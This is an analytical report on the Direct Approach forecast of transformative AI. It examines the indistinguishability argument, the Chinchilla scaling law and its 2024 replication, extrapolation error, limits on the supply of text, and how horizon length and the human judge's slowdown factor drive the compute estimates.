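Barnett and Besiroglu model a human judge as an ideal observer who learns more slowly by a constant factor, so she reaches the same conclusion given enough text. This assumption doesn't fit a fault that she cannot see at all, because more pages with the same fault won't help her. The reviewer of their report made a related objection that a judge who knew she was updating too slowly could correct for it and speed up. He suspected that people also make errors, sometimes taking as a sign of a human author what an ideal reasoner would take as a sign of a model. Experiments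 on real readers have found many such errors.

Using a human judge also removes the mathematical limit on hidden faults. One of the slowdown factors that Barnett and Besiroglu plot is 50. At that factor, if a human judge needs one paper to identify a model, the ideal observer needs only a fiftieth of a paper. A whole human-written paper then gives the ideal observer about 88 nats of evidence against the model, and the limit on *v* is almost 100 per cent. The formula therefore allows the fault to appear in all the model's papers. The argument for competence now depends on the human judge's ability to notice whatever matters.

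Epoch AI treats the slowdown factor partly as a choice of standard. A lower factor means that a model must fool a more intelligent judge before it can replace human workers. Convergence Analysis defends using a human judge by arguing that AI will be transformative when its work is good enough for humans, rather than for an ideal reasoner. This argument is reasonable for advertisements or novels but less convincing for bridges and drugs, because whether they work doesn't depend on what reviewers thought of them.

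Still, science already depends on human reviewers, who miss errors in papers by human authors too. The training described by the scaling law also lowers the loss rather than teaching the model to fool the judge, and departures from human text can raise the loss whether or not a reader would notice them. Hidden faults should therefore become rarer along with visible ones, though not necessarily at the same rate. A developer who trained a model to win the judge's approval would lose some of this protection.

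### New discoveries

An early objection to Barnett's formula was that it might measure only how well a model can restate what people already know. A model learns from existing papers, but science advances through results that are not in them.

Barnett thought this was a good point, but replied that he was trying to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, not how hard it is to copy a set of texts exactly. Epoch AI later described thinking reliably as giving coherent reasons that take the context into account and lead to a true and relevant conclusion. The sequences have to be long enough to include the hardest parts of an intellectual task. Barnett also pointed out that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, could already write new poems. He took this as a sign that models learn the skills that let people write, instead of just learning to reproduce their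 training text.

A new poem is much easier to produce than a new theorem, so the example does not prove much. The argument from indistinguishability gives a better reply. Papers by human scientists normally add something to the earlier literature. A judge who knew that literature would notice if an author never added anything, so a model that only restated old results would not pass for a human scientist.

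This reply is weaker for rare discoveries. Suppose that one human paper in 1,000 contains a breakthrough, and that a model writes just like human scientists except that it never produces one. An ordinary paper is then about 1.001 times as likely to come from the model as from a human. The ideal observer would have to read about 2,200 ordinary papers before she was 90 per cent confident that a model was writing them. The model could therefore pass for a typical scientist over hundreds of papers without being able to make a major discovery. How much this matters depends on how far progress relies on breakthroughs and on what many competent ordinary papers could achieve without them.

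### Experiments and unwritten work

Scientists propose hypotheses, devise experiments and collect data before they write a paper. Barnett simplified this to the single task of writing high-quality papers. He reasoned that if the papers really are good, and their authors have not faked the results or searched the data for something publishable, the process that produced them presumably included all the essential steps.

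A language model on its own has no laboratory, so it can only guess the melting point of a new compound. A judge who measures the compound will catch a wrong guess. If the rules don't let the judge measure it, the model can pass without being able to do the research.

Harnad had noticed the same gap in the Turing test. A computer pen-pal could not tell you the colour of a flower you enclosed with your letter. He therefore argued for a Total Turing Test, in which the machine must match what people can do in the physical world as well as what they can write.

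Barnett agreed that science requires looking at the world. He said that he mainly wanted to predict when language models would reason as reliably as humans over long sequences, and that this might not have a large scientific or economic effect straight away. The compute bound covers only this kind of reasoning.

The method suits mathematics better, because proofs don't require a laboratory and a capable judge can check them from the text. In Epoch AI's restatement, Barnett argues, as an example, that an AI whose mathematics papers are indistinguishable from human ones must be at least as competent as human mathematicians.

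Published papers also leave out drafts and dead ends. A mathematician may fill a notebook before she finds a proof, but a model that imitates only the finished paper has to write the proof from left to right without the notebook. Imitation can then be harder than the work itself, as in Cao and Vempala's example of a text that states a large number before listing its prime factors. A developer who lets the model work through the problem before writing the paper may need less training compute than the bound suggests.

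### From a capable model to a changed economy

The Direct Approach calculates how much training compute is enough for imitation. If indistinguishability implies competence, the same amount is enough for competence at the imitated task. The calculation does not show whether that amount is also enough to transform the economy. Barnett acknowledged that he had assumed transformative AI would follow once high-quality AI thinkers were developed. He had not defended this assumption and found it questionable.

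AI might need less compute to transform society than to do science competently. Convergence Analysis notes that it could do so without automating research, perhaps before it can write convincing papers. But transformation could also take longer, because it depends on things that more training cannot provide.

Barnett argued for the economic step separately in Epoch AI's compute-based framework. Developers can copy software cheaply, so the number of AI workers could grow much faster than a human population. More workers produce more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once. In simple models of economic growth, AI that can replace human workers therefore raises the growth rate at least tenfold. Physical work might remain hard to automate, but people can do nearly 40 per cent of US jobs entirely remotely, and these jobs account for a disproportionate share of national output. Barnett's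 main criterion for transformative AI was yearly world output 30 per cent above its previous peak.

Barnett also thought explosive growth was unlikely within four years, even if the software arrived immediately. In May 2023, he estimated that all the AI hardware in the world was worth less than $75 billion and could perform at most about 10^22 operations per second. If an AI worker needed 10^15 operations per second, a median estimate for the human brain, this hardware could run about 10 million workers, compared with a human labour force of around 3 billion. Building a chip factory takes about three years, and businesses need time to adopt any new technology.

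The Direct Approach bounds only the compute for training a model. Running millions of copies of it is a separate demand on hardware, but Epoch AI's interactive model counts transformative AI as having arrived in the first year when developers can afford the training run.

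## What the fitted scaling law says about compute

The detection formula requires a reducible loss, which the Chinchilla law gives for any amount of training compute. But the law was fitted to fairly small training runs, and the Direct Approach extrapolates it to compute levels more than ten orders of magnitude beyond them. Over that range, small differences in the fitted constants produce large differences in the compute requirement.

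### How DeepMind obtained the law

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division in three ways.

1. They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and noted the lowest loss that any run had reached for each amount of compute.
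2. They fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, varied the model size within each, and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss.
3. They fitted a single formula to the final losses from both sets of runs.

The third method produced the constants of the Chinchilla law:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is E, the irreducible loss. The second is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for taking a limited number of training steps on a limited sample of text. Theoretical results for simpler systems suggest exponents of about one half. The fitted exponents are lower, so the loss falls more slowly.

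All three methods implied that Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, was too large for the amount of compute used to train it. The team therefore used the same amount, about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, to train Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task.

Chinchilla's success is better evidence for the advice about dividing a compute budget than for the formula as a long-range forecast of the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales. They also noticed a slight curve in the relation between compute and the lowest achievable loss, so projections from their smallest models differed from those from their larger ones. They left this for future work.

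### From compute to tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C = 6ND, where C is the training compute. With C fixed, a larger model has to read less text. The loss is lowest when moving a little compute either way no longer helps, which happens when α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β. Solving this together with C = 6ND gives the best model size and amount of text:

N = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) · (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

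Putting these back into the law, both penalties turn out to shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss = K · (C/6)^(−αβ/(α+β)), where K = A·G^(−α) + B·G^β

With the published constants, K is about 814 and the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28/0.62, or 0.154. The number of tokens a judge needs to detect the model's text is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, so it grows as C^0.154. Increasing that number tenfold therefore takes 10^(1/0.154), or roughly three million, times as much compute. Doubling it takes about 90 times as much.

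The relation between compute and k-performance is a straight line only on Barnett and Besiroglu's chart, where both axes are logarithmic. They describe it as linear, and Convergence Analysis repeats the description. If it were linear in the ordinary sense, ten times the tokens would require ten times the compute.

The next table applies the detection formula to the published constants, for an ideal observer at 90 per cent confidence.

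| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss (nats per token) | Tokens the ideal observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10^23 (Chinchilla) | 0.24 | 7 |
| 10^25 | 0.16 | 11 |
| 10^27 | 0.077 | 23 |
| 10^30 | 0.027 | 66 |
| 10^35 | 0.0045 | 388 |
| 10^40 | 0.0008 | 2,275 |

Barnett thought 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough for a model to pass for human over more than the length of a scientific paper. At that level of compute, the ideal observer still needs only about 290 words to tell the model's text from human text. The rest of the length has to come from the slowdown factor, which accounts for human judges needing more text than the ideal observer.

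The small exponent also magnifies errors. An error of 10 per cent in the reducible loss makes the compute requirement wrong by a factor of almost two, and an error of a factor of two makes it wrong by a factor of 90.

One discrepancy in Epoch's material is harmless by this measure. The page for the interactive model gives A as 306, where Hoffmann and colleagues have 406.4. This is probably a misprint, since Convergence Analysis lists 406 among the constants for Epoch's notebook. A simulation that used 306 would give about 14 per cent more tokens at any compute level and lower the compute requirement by a factor of 2.3.

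### The 2024 replication

Epoch's researchers could not obtain the losses behind the law, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) they recovered the values from a chart. Each training run was a dot whose position showed the model size and compute and whose colour showed the loss. They read the positions and colours from the image file, which gave them 245 runs. Because the colour scale had 256 shades, each recovered loss is accurate to only about 0.01 nats.

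They excluded five runs with unusually high losses, in which the models were trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and fitted the same formula to the other 240. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeated the fit on 4,000 random resamples of the runs.

| Constant | Published value | Replication | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
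| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The differences in E and β are far too large to be due to chance. The third term of the law is less uncertain than B, which has a huge standard error. A higher B combined with a higher β gives almost the same losses over the range of the data, so the fit cannot estimate either one precisely on its own.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes of the visibly poor fit. One, which accounts for most of it, is that the published paper rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28. This inflates the third term by about 13 per cent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The rounding hardly matters for the Direct Approach, since with the unrounded constants the ideal observer needs 430 tokens at 10^35 FLOP instead of 388.

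The second cause matters more. Hoffmann's team averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them, which made their fitting program stop before it reached the best values. One of the lead authors confirmed the mistake after the first version of the replication came out. Without his confirmation, one might blame the discrepancy on the data, which were recovered from colours in a chart.

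The early stop also explains why the original confidence intervals were so narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that the best model size grows as compute to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, and their own 80 per cent interval is about 50 times wider. The corrected law implies roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, in line with Hoffmann's first two methods and with Chinchilla itself. The original constants implied about 70.

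With the new constants, the same algebra gives an exponent of 0.178 instead of 0.154. Ten times as many tokens now requires 10^5.6, or about 400,000, times as much compute. If the errors in α and β are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the 5.6 is about 5.2 to 6.1. The last column below uses the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained when they kept the five outliers, which raise E to 1.89 and β to 0.45.

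| Training compute (FLOP) | Ideal-observer tokens, published constants | Replication | Replication with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10^23 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| 10^25 | 11 | 19 | 25 |
| 10^30 | 66 | 145 | 240 |
| 10^35 | 388 | 1,130 | 2,280 |
| 10^40 | 2,275 | 8,780 | 21,700 |

For a model of Chinchilla's size and training, the published law predicts a total loss of 1.94 nats and the replication predicts 1.97. These totals, which could be checked by measurement, differ by only about two per cent. But the Direct Approach uses the reducible part of the loss, which is 0.25 nats under the published law and 0.16 under the replication, more than a third lower.

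The effect on the compute requirement is large. To reach 1,000 ideal-observer tokens, a developer would need about 5 × 10^37 FLOP according to the published constants and 5 × 10^34 according to the replication. When Convergence Analysis put the new constants into a copy of Epoch's notebook, the median requirement for transformative AI fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, which also brought the forecast dates forward. (The notebook and the interactive model give different results, so these medians do not carry over from one to the other.)

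To allow for error in the constants, Epoch AI's interactive model draws each one from a normal distribution around its central value, with a standard deviation of 25 for A and B and 0.05 for α and β. That spread is far too narrow to cover the replication, whose value for B is 67 standard deviations away. If the draws are independent, as the description suggests, many of them would also fit the original training runs badly. For instance, raising β by 0.05 without changing B lowers the predicted loss for Chinchilla by 0.12 nats, more than three times the gap between the published law and the replication.

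### How far the curve can be trusted

A model with 16 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, the largest values in Hoffmann's experiments, would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. A forecast at 10^35 FLOP therefore extends the curve by more than twelve orders of magnitude, and results from Chinchilla and Gopher confirm the curve over about the first of these.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the law holds up well for its original use, deciding how to divide compute between parameters and text. A developer can make that decision without knowing E, because adding the same constant to every loss doesn't change which model is best for a given budget. But the Direct Approach depends on how far the loss is from E.

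*Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with an alternative that keeps its exponents but couples the effects of model size and data. It tests both on several collections of training runs and separates predictions inside the fitted range from those outside it. In the four cases with results both inside the range and far beyond it, the Chinchilla formula's error was three to seven times larger far beyond the range than inside it, although the formula had explained more than 95 per cent of the variation in the fitted losses in all four cases and over 99 per cent in two.

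The alternative formula's advantage over the Chinchilla formula outside the range depended on which runs were used. On one full collection of runs, it cut the error inside the range from 0.77 to 0.41, but its error far outside was nearly as large as the Chinchilla formula's, at 2.32 against 2.46. On a smaller selection from the same collection, its error outside the range was much lower as well, at 1.57 against 9.82. A good fit to the existing runs is evidently a poor guide to which formula will better predict distant ones.

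A related problem is that quite different models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines this effect in the estimation of scaling laws. It cites one work on systematic biases in the parabola fits of Hoffmann's second method, and another whose title describes scaling laws that "extrapolate 300x past the fit". If extrapolating by 300x, or about two and a half orders of magnitude, is notable enough to put in a title in 2026, nobody has good grounds for confidence in an extrapolation of twelve orders of magnitude.

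The scaling law could fail in either direction. The loss could level off sooner than the curve predicts, or a better training method could make it fall faster. It is therefore reasonable to widen the distribution of compute requirements on both sides by more than the standard errors of the fit, because those assume that the formula is correct.

### Whether E is the entropy of text

Hoffmann and colleagues inferred E from the shape of the fitted curve. They said E should correspond to the entropy of natural text but did not measure that entropy separately.

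A reader of Barnett's February 2023 forum post, *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, objected that E need not be related to entropy. The reader said E is only the loss that one architecture, trained in one way on one body of text, could reach in the limit, and that other architectures would have different limits.

Barnett accepted the description but thought the objection could be answered. Entropy can be defined as the limit that a series of ever more capable models approaches, and E is a limit of the same kind. If the set of functions the models can represent is large enough, the two should be equal. He added that we can't be sure real models would converge on the entropy of English, and that there was reason to think they wouldn't, because a model's context window limits how much preceding text it can take in.

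Barnett's answer works as a definition, but E and the true entropy differ even in theory because of the context window. In Hoffmann and colleagues' derivation, E is the loss of a perfect predictor that sees only the preceding text up to a maximum length. Scheibner and colleagues found that more distant context still helps to predict web text, so the true entropy is somewhat below E. A judge who remembers the start of a long document may therefore find the human version more predictable than any model with a short window could.

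If the true entropy were even 0.01 nats per token below the limit that the models approach, their divergence from human text would never fall below that gap, and the ideal observer would never need more than about 176 tokens, whatever the compute. With the replication's constants, she would need 79 tokens at 10^30 FLOP instead of 145, and 152 at 10^35 instead of 1,130. With a gap of 0.1 nats, she would never need more than 18.

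No fit to the existing runs could rule out a gap of 0.01 nats between the curve's limit and the entropy of text. That gap is a third of the standard error on E in the replication, and about as large as the error in each loss that Besiroglu and colleagues read off the chart. More precise loss measurements wouldn't help much, because they would locate the limit but not the entropy.

The fitted E could also be too low, in which case the published forecast would be too pessimistic about the models. The replication raised E by 0.12 nats, which is one reason its models look closer to human text. Developers can also lengthen the context window, which should shrink the part of the gap that comes from text that no longer fits in the window. But a law fitted to models with short windows does not show how much compute models with longer windows would need.

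### Web text and scientific text

Hoffmann's team fitted the law to models trained on a collection of general text called MassiveText. During training, 45 per cent of the text came from one large set of web pages, 10 per cent from another, 30 per cent from books, 10 per cent from news, 4 per cent from computer code and 1 per cent from Wikipedia. The collection had no separate scientific portion, although the books and web pages surely include some science.

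Barnett would have preferred scaling data from scientific tasks, but he had none.

In the original paper's one test on other kinds of text, Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their second method on web pages and on code from GitHub. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50 for web pages and 0.53 for code, compared with 0.49 for the full collection. They concluded that the kind of text makes little difference, as long as models train on it no more than once.

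This conclusion about how to divide compute does not show that the loss falls equally fast on every kind of text. In the law, the best division depends on β/(α+β), while the speed at which the reducible loss falls depends on αβ/(α+β). If α and β were both half as large for scientific writing as for web text, the best division would be the same, but passing for human text over ten times as many tokens would take 10^13 times as much compute instead of 10^6.5 times. A test on scientific text would therefore have to measure the losses themselves.

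Another of Barnett's readers argued that developers have probably already trained on all the scientific papers they can get, so additional data will mostly have little to do with science. The average loss could then keep falling without the models getting any better at science.

An extreme case shows how far the average loss could differ from the loss on scientific papers. Suppose papers make up one per cent of the text, and a model predicts everything else perfectly but has a reducible loss of one nat per token on the papers. The overall reducible loss is then 0.01 nats per token, so the ideal observer needs 176 tokens. If she reads only scientific papers, she needs about two. Real models learn a good deal about scientific English from other text, so the true discrepancy must be much smaller. It could also go the other way if papers are more regular than the web. The original law doesn't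 show which is the case.

### The supply of human text

The law also requires an enormous amount of text. At 10^35 FLOP, the best split of compute according to the replication is a model with about 4 × 10^16 parameters trained on 4 × 10^17 tokens, almost 300,000 times as much text as Chinchilla was trained on. The published constants require ten times as many tokens as that. Hoffmann and colleagues had already seen the problem at a smaller scale, when their first method implied that a model with 10 trillion parameters should be trained on 216 trillion tokens. They stressed that collecting data would matter as much as engineering.

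The amount of usable human text is uncertain, so I use 3 × 10^14 tokens as a round figure for illustration, about 200 times Chinchilla's training text. If a developer has only this much text but can make the model arbitrarily large, the second term of the law approaches zero and the third stays at B/D^β. That leaves a reducible loss of 0.036 nats with the published constants and 0.011 nats with the replication's. The table shows the most tokens the ideal observer could ever need, for this supply of text and for supplies ten times smaller and larger.

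| Usable human text (tokens) | Limit, published constants | Limit, replication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 | 25 | 72 |
| 3 × 10^14 | 48 | 167 |
| 3 × 10^15 | 92 | 387 |

A tenfold error in the estimated supply of text changes the limit by only about a factor of two, so the conclusion doesn't depend on an exact count. With a limited supply, adding compute soon stops helping. With 3 × 10^14 tokens of training text and the replication's constants, raising the training compute from 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP increases the number of tokens the ideal observer needs to tell model text from human text from about 124 to about 165. With unlimited training text, the same increase in compute would raise that number from 145 to 1,130.

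Epoch AI's interactive model sets no limit on the supply of text. It counts better algorithms as extra compute, but an algorithm that only halves the computation per token does not reduce the amount of text needed for training. To overcome a shortage of text, developers would need algorithms that learn more from each token.

Developers can stretch the supply of text by training on it more than once, and Chinchilla's training already went through Wikipedia 3.4 times. But the law treats every token as new, and Hoffmann and colleagues left training with many repetitions to future work. Developers can also let a model look up passages from a large library while it predicts. Hoffmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which this had roughly the effect of ten times as many training tokens, which would about double the limit in the table. Finally, developers can train on model-written text or on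 material other than text, but the Chinchilla law does not predict how either would affect the loss on human writing.

Whether the limit on the supply of text blocks the forecast depends on the judge. With a slowdown factor of 50, a human reader would need up to about 2,400 tokens to tell model text from human text with the published constants, and 8,300 with the replication's. Epoch AI puts the average scientific paper at 5,600 tokens, so a model held back by the supply of text could pass for human over a whole paper with the replication's constants but not with the published ones.

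## How long the text must pass, and how good the judge is

The scaling law relates training compute to the number of tokens an ideal observer needs to tell model text from human text. Barnett and Besiroglu needed two more numbers to estimate the compute required for transformative AI. The horizon length is how many tokens of a model's work must pass for human before the model counts as competent at the task. The slowdown factor is how many times more text a skilled human judge needs than the ideal observer. Nobody had measured either, so they asked their colleagues at Epoch for estimates and averaged the answers.

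Barnett and Besiroglu averaged the answers with an arithmetic or a geometric mean, whichever they thought more appropriate. If one colleague had answered 2,000 tokens and another 200,000, the arithmetic mean would be 101,000 and the geometric mean 20,000. With the published Chinchilla constants, the arithmetic mean would require nearly 40,000 times as much compute as the geometric mean.

### A scientific paper as the yardstick

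Epoch AI wanted a task that would probably speed up economic growth considerably if it were automated cheaply, and it considered scientific research a strong candidate. In a blog post that Convergence Analysis quotes, Epoch called automating science the most likely way for a "pure software system" to be transformative. Discoveries made by software can be useful even in physical work that software cannot do, such as bricklaying.

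In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett defined the horizon as the length over which the most complex reasoning in a task should emerge. For science he suggested the length of an average paper, which he put at 3,000 to 10,000 words, or about 4,000 to 13,000 tokens. Epoch AI later used a survey of 120 million papers, in which the average length in 2014 was 8.4 pages. At 500 words a page, that makes 4,200 words or 5,600 tokens. (Epoch AI's footnote gives the conversion rate as 0.75 tokens per word, but the total is correct for 0.75 words per token.)

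The poll produced a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve. Its 80 per cent interval runs from 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) to 222,000 tokens (a long book). Its median is the geometric mean of the two ends, about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four average papers. About three quarters of the probability lies above the length of one paper, although Epoch AI describes the distribution as anchored to a typical manuscript.

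### Reasons for a longer or shorter horizon

One reader of Barnett's post doubted that the length of the finished paper was the right measure. An equation describing part of nature may be short, but finding it means keeping many things in mind at once. Einstein worked for about eight years towards his field equations, which fit on one line.

The horizon could be much longer if it had to cover the work behind a paper. For a rough estimate, suppose a researcher thinks in words at about the speed of speech, 150 words a minute. She would get through 96,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so the top of the polled range would cover a little over two days of her work. A three-month project would take almost six million tokens. With the poll's median slowdown factor and the published constants, a model would need about 10^51 FLOP to pass for human over that length, slightly above the top of the range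 Barnett criticised in Bio Anchors.

That is surely too pessimistic. Over three months, a researcher forgets most of her thoughts, writes down the useful ones and starts each day from her notes. If each stretch of reasoning is fairly short and the model writes down the results for the next one, it might do the whole project without being convincing over millions of tokens at a time.

The same argument suggests that the horizon could be shorter than a paper. Barnett's definition requires only enough text to include the hardest reasoning, which in a mathematics paper may be a one-page lemma. A model could also transform the economy through much shorter pieces of work, such as answering customers or fixing small bugs in programs. But the method limits how short the horizon can be, since a horizon of 500 words would put the requirement at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, only twice the largest training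 run when Barnett and Besiroglu wrote.

For an upper bound, a horizon that is too long does less harm than one that is too short, because it only loosens the bound. Convergence Analysis suggests that a model might have to fool the judge over a larger body of literature than a single paper. The polled median of four papers allows for this to a small extent.

### Two models of a human reader

By the detection formula, the ideal observer identifies Chinchilla's writing after about seven tokens. No human reader could do that, so the slowdown factor has to account for a large gap between human readers and the ideal observer. Barnett and Besiroglu give two reasons why people need more text.

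In the first, people update too slowly. After each piece of evidence, the judge's odds change according to

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(Bayes factor)/slowdown,

where the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio that the ideal observer uses. Suppose a passage takes the ideal observer from even odds to nine to one, or 90 per cent confidence. A judge with a slowdown factor of 2 reaches only three to one. At a factor of 53, she reaches 1.04 to one, which is 51 per cent confidence.

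The second explanation is that people miss most of the evidence. Someone checking whether a program made a picture looks for obvious artifacts, although in theory a single pixel could be strong evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu suppose that the judge notices each piece of evidence with a fixed probability, called the attending fraction. She gives the evidence its full weight if she notices it and ignores it otherwise. An attending fraction of one in 53 means she notices about one token in 53.

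On average, the judge gains the same evidence per token in both models. If the KL divergence is D nats per token, a judge who divides all her evidence by 53 gains D/53 nats per token, and so does a judge who notices only 1/53 of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore set the slowdown factor equal to one divided by the attending fraction, and use the slow-updating model in the rest of their report.

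However, the two judges differ in how often they are right. The inattentive judge correctly weighs the evidence she notices, so when she stops at 90 per cent confidence she is right about 90 per cent of the time. The slow judge also stops when she says she is 90 per cent sure, but by then the ideal observer's total has reached 53 times the usual threshold, about 117 nats. The true odds are then more than 10^50 to one, so she is practically never wrong.

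She also reads about 25 per cent more text than the inattentive judge, because none of her trials end in the wrong verdict. This lowers the compute requirement by a factor of about four, which is small for this forecast. The difference in accuracy matters more, because it determines whether a judge can eliminate her slowdown.

### Judges who correct themselves and judges who misread

In his *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Nuño Sempere objects that a judge who knew she was slow could speed up. This seriously undermines the assumption of a slow judge. After a few dozen texts, she would see that she was always right when she claimed to be 90 per cent sure. Her running total is exactly the ideal observer's total divided by 53, so she could become an ideal observer just by multiplying it by 53.

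It does not work against the inattentive judge. Her confidence already matches her accuracy, and she can't recover evidence she never noticed. A large slowdown factor is therefore plausible only if it comes mainly from limited attention. Training could still teach her what to look for. Barnett and Besiroglu expected volunteers to improve with practice, and proposed paying them for speed and for being right about as often as their stated confidence implies. So the factor must depend on the judge's experience, and if training halves the factor, the compute requirement becomes about 90 times larger.

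The forecast also depends on the slowdown factor staying the same as models improve. Readers notice contradictions, strange facts and clumsy phrases, but miss small differences in how often a model uses certain words. If better training removes the conspicuous faults first, the factor will grow and the calculated requirement will be too high; if it removes them last, the requirement will be too low. Barnett and Besiroglu predicted a constant factor and suggested testing this on models whose text differs from human text by different amounts.

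Sempere also suspected that people misread some of the evidence, which would look quite different from a slowdown. A judge who noticed everything but unknowingly read 49 per cent of the evidence backwards would, on average, make a fiftieth of the ideal observer's progress towards the truth, because her mistakes would almost cancel her correct readings.

But she won't take 50 times as long, because each piece of evidence still moves her total by its full amount. The total wanders and soon reaches one of the thresholds by chance. If every token carries only a little evidence, she becomes confident and stops after about 1.4 times as many tokens as the ideal observer, but she is right only 51 per cent of the time, which is barely better than guessing. If she misread more than half of the evidence, reading more would lead her towards the wrong answer, and no slowdown factor could describe her.

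Research on how people update their beliefs gives some reason to expect this kind of judge. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people reacted too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones in a controlled experiment, in betting markets and in financial markets. When a model is good, each token is a very weak signal. A reader who overreacts to such signals would become confident too early, the opposite of what the slow-updating model assumes.

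This result may not apply directly to reading, because Augenblick and colleagues studied how people weigh information they receive, and a reader may not notice the statistical evidence in a word at all. She may miss most of the evidence and still make too much of the little she does notice, such as a phrase she associates with language models.

### What the poll said, and a calibration by eye

Epoch AI's staff put the median slowdown factor at 53.1, with a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. Epoch AI called the factor perhaps the most subjective parameter in its model, because there were no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can identify model-written text.

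Barnett checked the slowdown factor without an experiment. He looked at a chart of the number of tokens a judge needs at each level of compute, with separate lines for slowdown factors of 2, 10, 50 and 250. He then asked over what length Chinchilla could reason coherently about 90 per cent of the time. The formula gives about 73 tokens, roughly the length of a tweet, with a factor of 10, and about 370, a very short blog post, with a factor of 50. Someone who thinks Chinchilla could manage the tweet but not the blog post should choose a factor of at least 10 but below 50.

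This was only an example, and the poll's median of 53 is more favorable to the models. A reader who tried the same exercise on ChatGPT got a factor of 25 to 75. Barnett wrote that this type of reasoning had persuaded him that 10^40 FLOP was a reasonable hard upper bound for transformative AI with 2022 algorithms. His central estimate was between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP.

The exercise tests whether text is coherent, not whether a judge can tell that a model wrote it. A passage can be coherent and still recognisable as a model's work, or incoherent in a way that many people's writing is too. But calibrating on a real model has a considerable advantage, because it makes the forecast depend less on the irreducible loss. Suppose careful readers need 200 tokens to identify Chinchilla. A paper is 28 times as long, so the reducible loss has to fall to 1/28 of Chinchilla's. The calculation doesn't use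 the absolute value of that loss or the slowdown factor.

This takes about 1.5 × 10^33 FLOP with the exponent from the published constants and about 8 × 10^31 with the exponent from the 2024 replication. These results differ by a factor of 20. In the usual calculation, which fixes the slowdown factor at 53, the results for one paper differ by a factor of more than 100. The calibration still assumes that the slowdown factor stays constant and that the scaling law holds over eight or nine orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla.

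### The compute requirement

The compute requirement is calculated from the detection formula, the scaling law and the polled numbers. Dividing the horizon length by the slowdown factor gives the number of tokens over which the model's output must pass for human text to the ideal observer, and the scaling law then gives the compute needed. The table shows calculations made for this report, at 90 per cent confidence and assuming unlimited training text.

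| Horizon and slowdown factor | Ideal-observer tokens | FLOP, published constants | FLOP, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper, 290 | 19 | 3 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^25 |
| One paper, 53 | 105 | 2 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^29 |
| One paper, 10 | 569 | 1 × 10^36 | 2 × 10^33 |
| Median horizon, 53 | 397 | 1 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^32 |
| One paper, ideal observer | 5,600 | 4 × 10^42 | 8 × 10^38 |

For a single paper, replacing the ideal observer with the median human judge lowers the compute requirement by about 11 orders of magnitude with the published constants and by almost 10 with the replication's. This step changes the answer more than any other in the method, and when Barnett and Besiroglu published, its only support was the opinion of a research team. With the replication's constants and a judge at the poll's 85th percentile, a model would need about 10^25 FLOP to pass for human over a whole paper,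 as much as the largest training run at the time had used.

If the errors in the two polled distributions are independent, combining them gives an 80 per cent interval from about 10^26 to 10^44 FLOP with the published constants, and from about 10^25 to 10^40 with the replication's. The true uncertainty is larger, because neither interval includes uncertainty about the scaling law. The errors also may not be independent. Someone with high standards for automated science would probably want both a long horizon and a very skilled judge, and both raise the requirement.

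### Two adjustments

About 7 per cent of this distribution lies below 10^25 FLOP, where developers had already trained models without producing transformative AI. Barnett and Besiroglu considered cutting off that part and rescaling the rest. But the probability would then jump from zero to its full value at 10^25 FLOP, even though failing to produce transformative AI with 10^25 FLOP is also some evidence that 2 × 10^25 would not be enough.

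Their solution treats the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more likely with larger training runs. In Epoch AI's version, the yearly rate rises as compute to the power 0.3 and reaches one expected arrival per year at the required amount. Each year without transformative AI is therefore evidence against low requirements. Epoch AI uses a simplified history of eight years at 10^17 FLOP, two at 10^23 and one at 10^25. Before rescaling, a requirement of 10^25 FLOP keeps about a fifth of its original probability, one of 10^27 keeps about two thirds, and one of 10^30 keeps 95 per cent.

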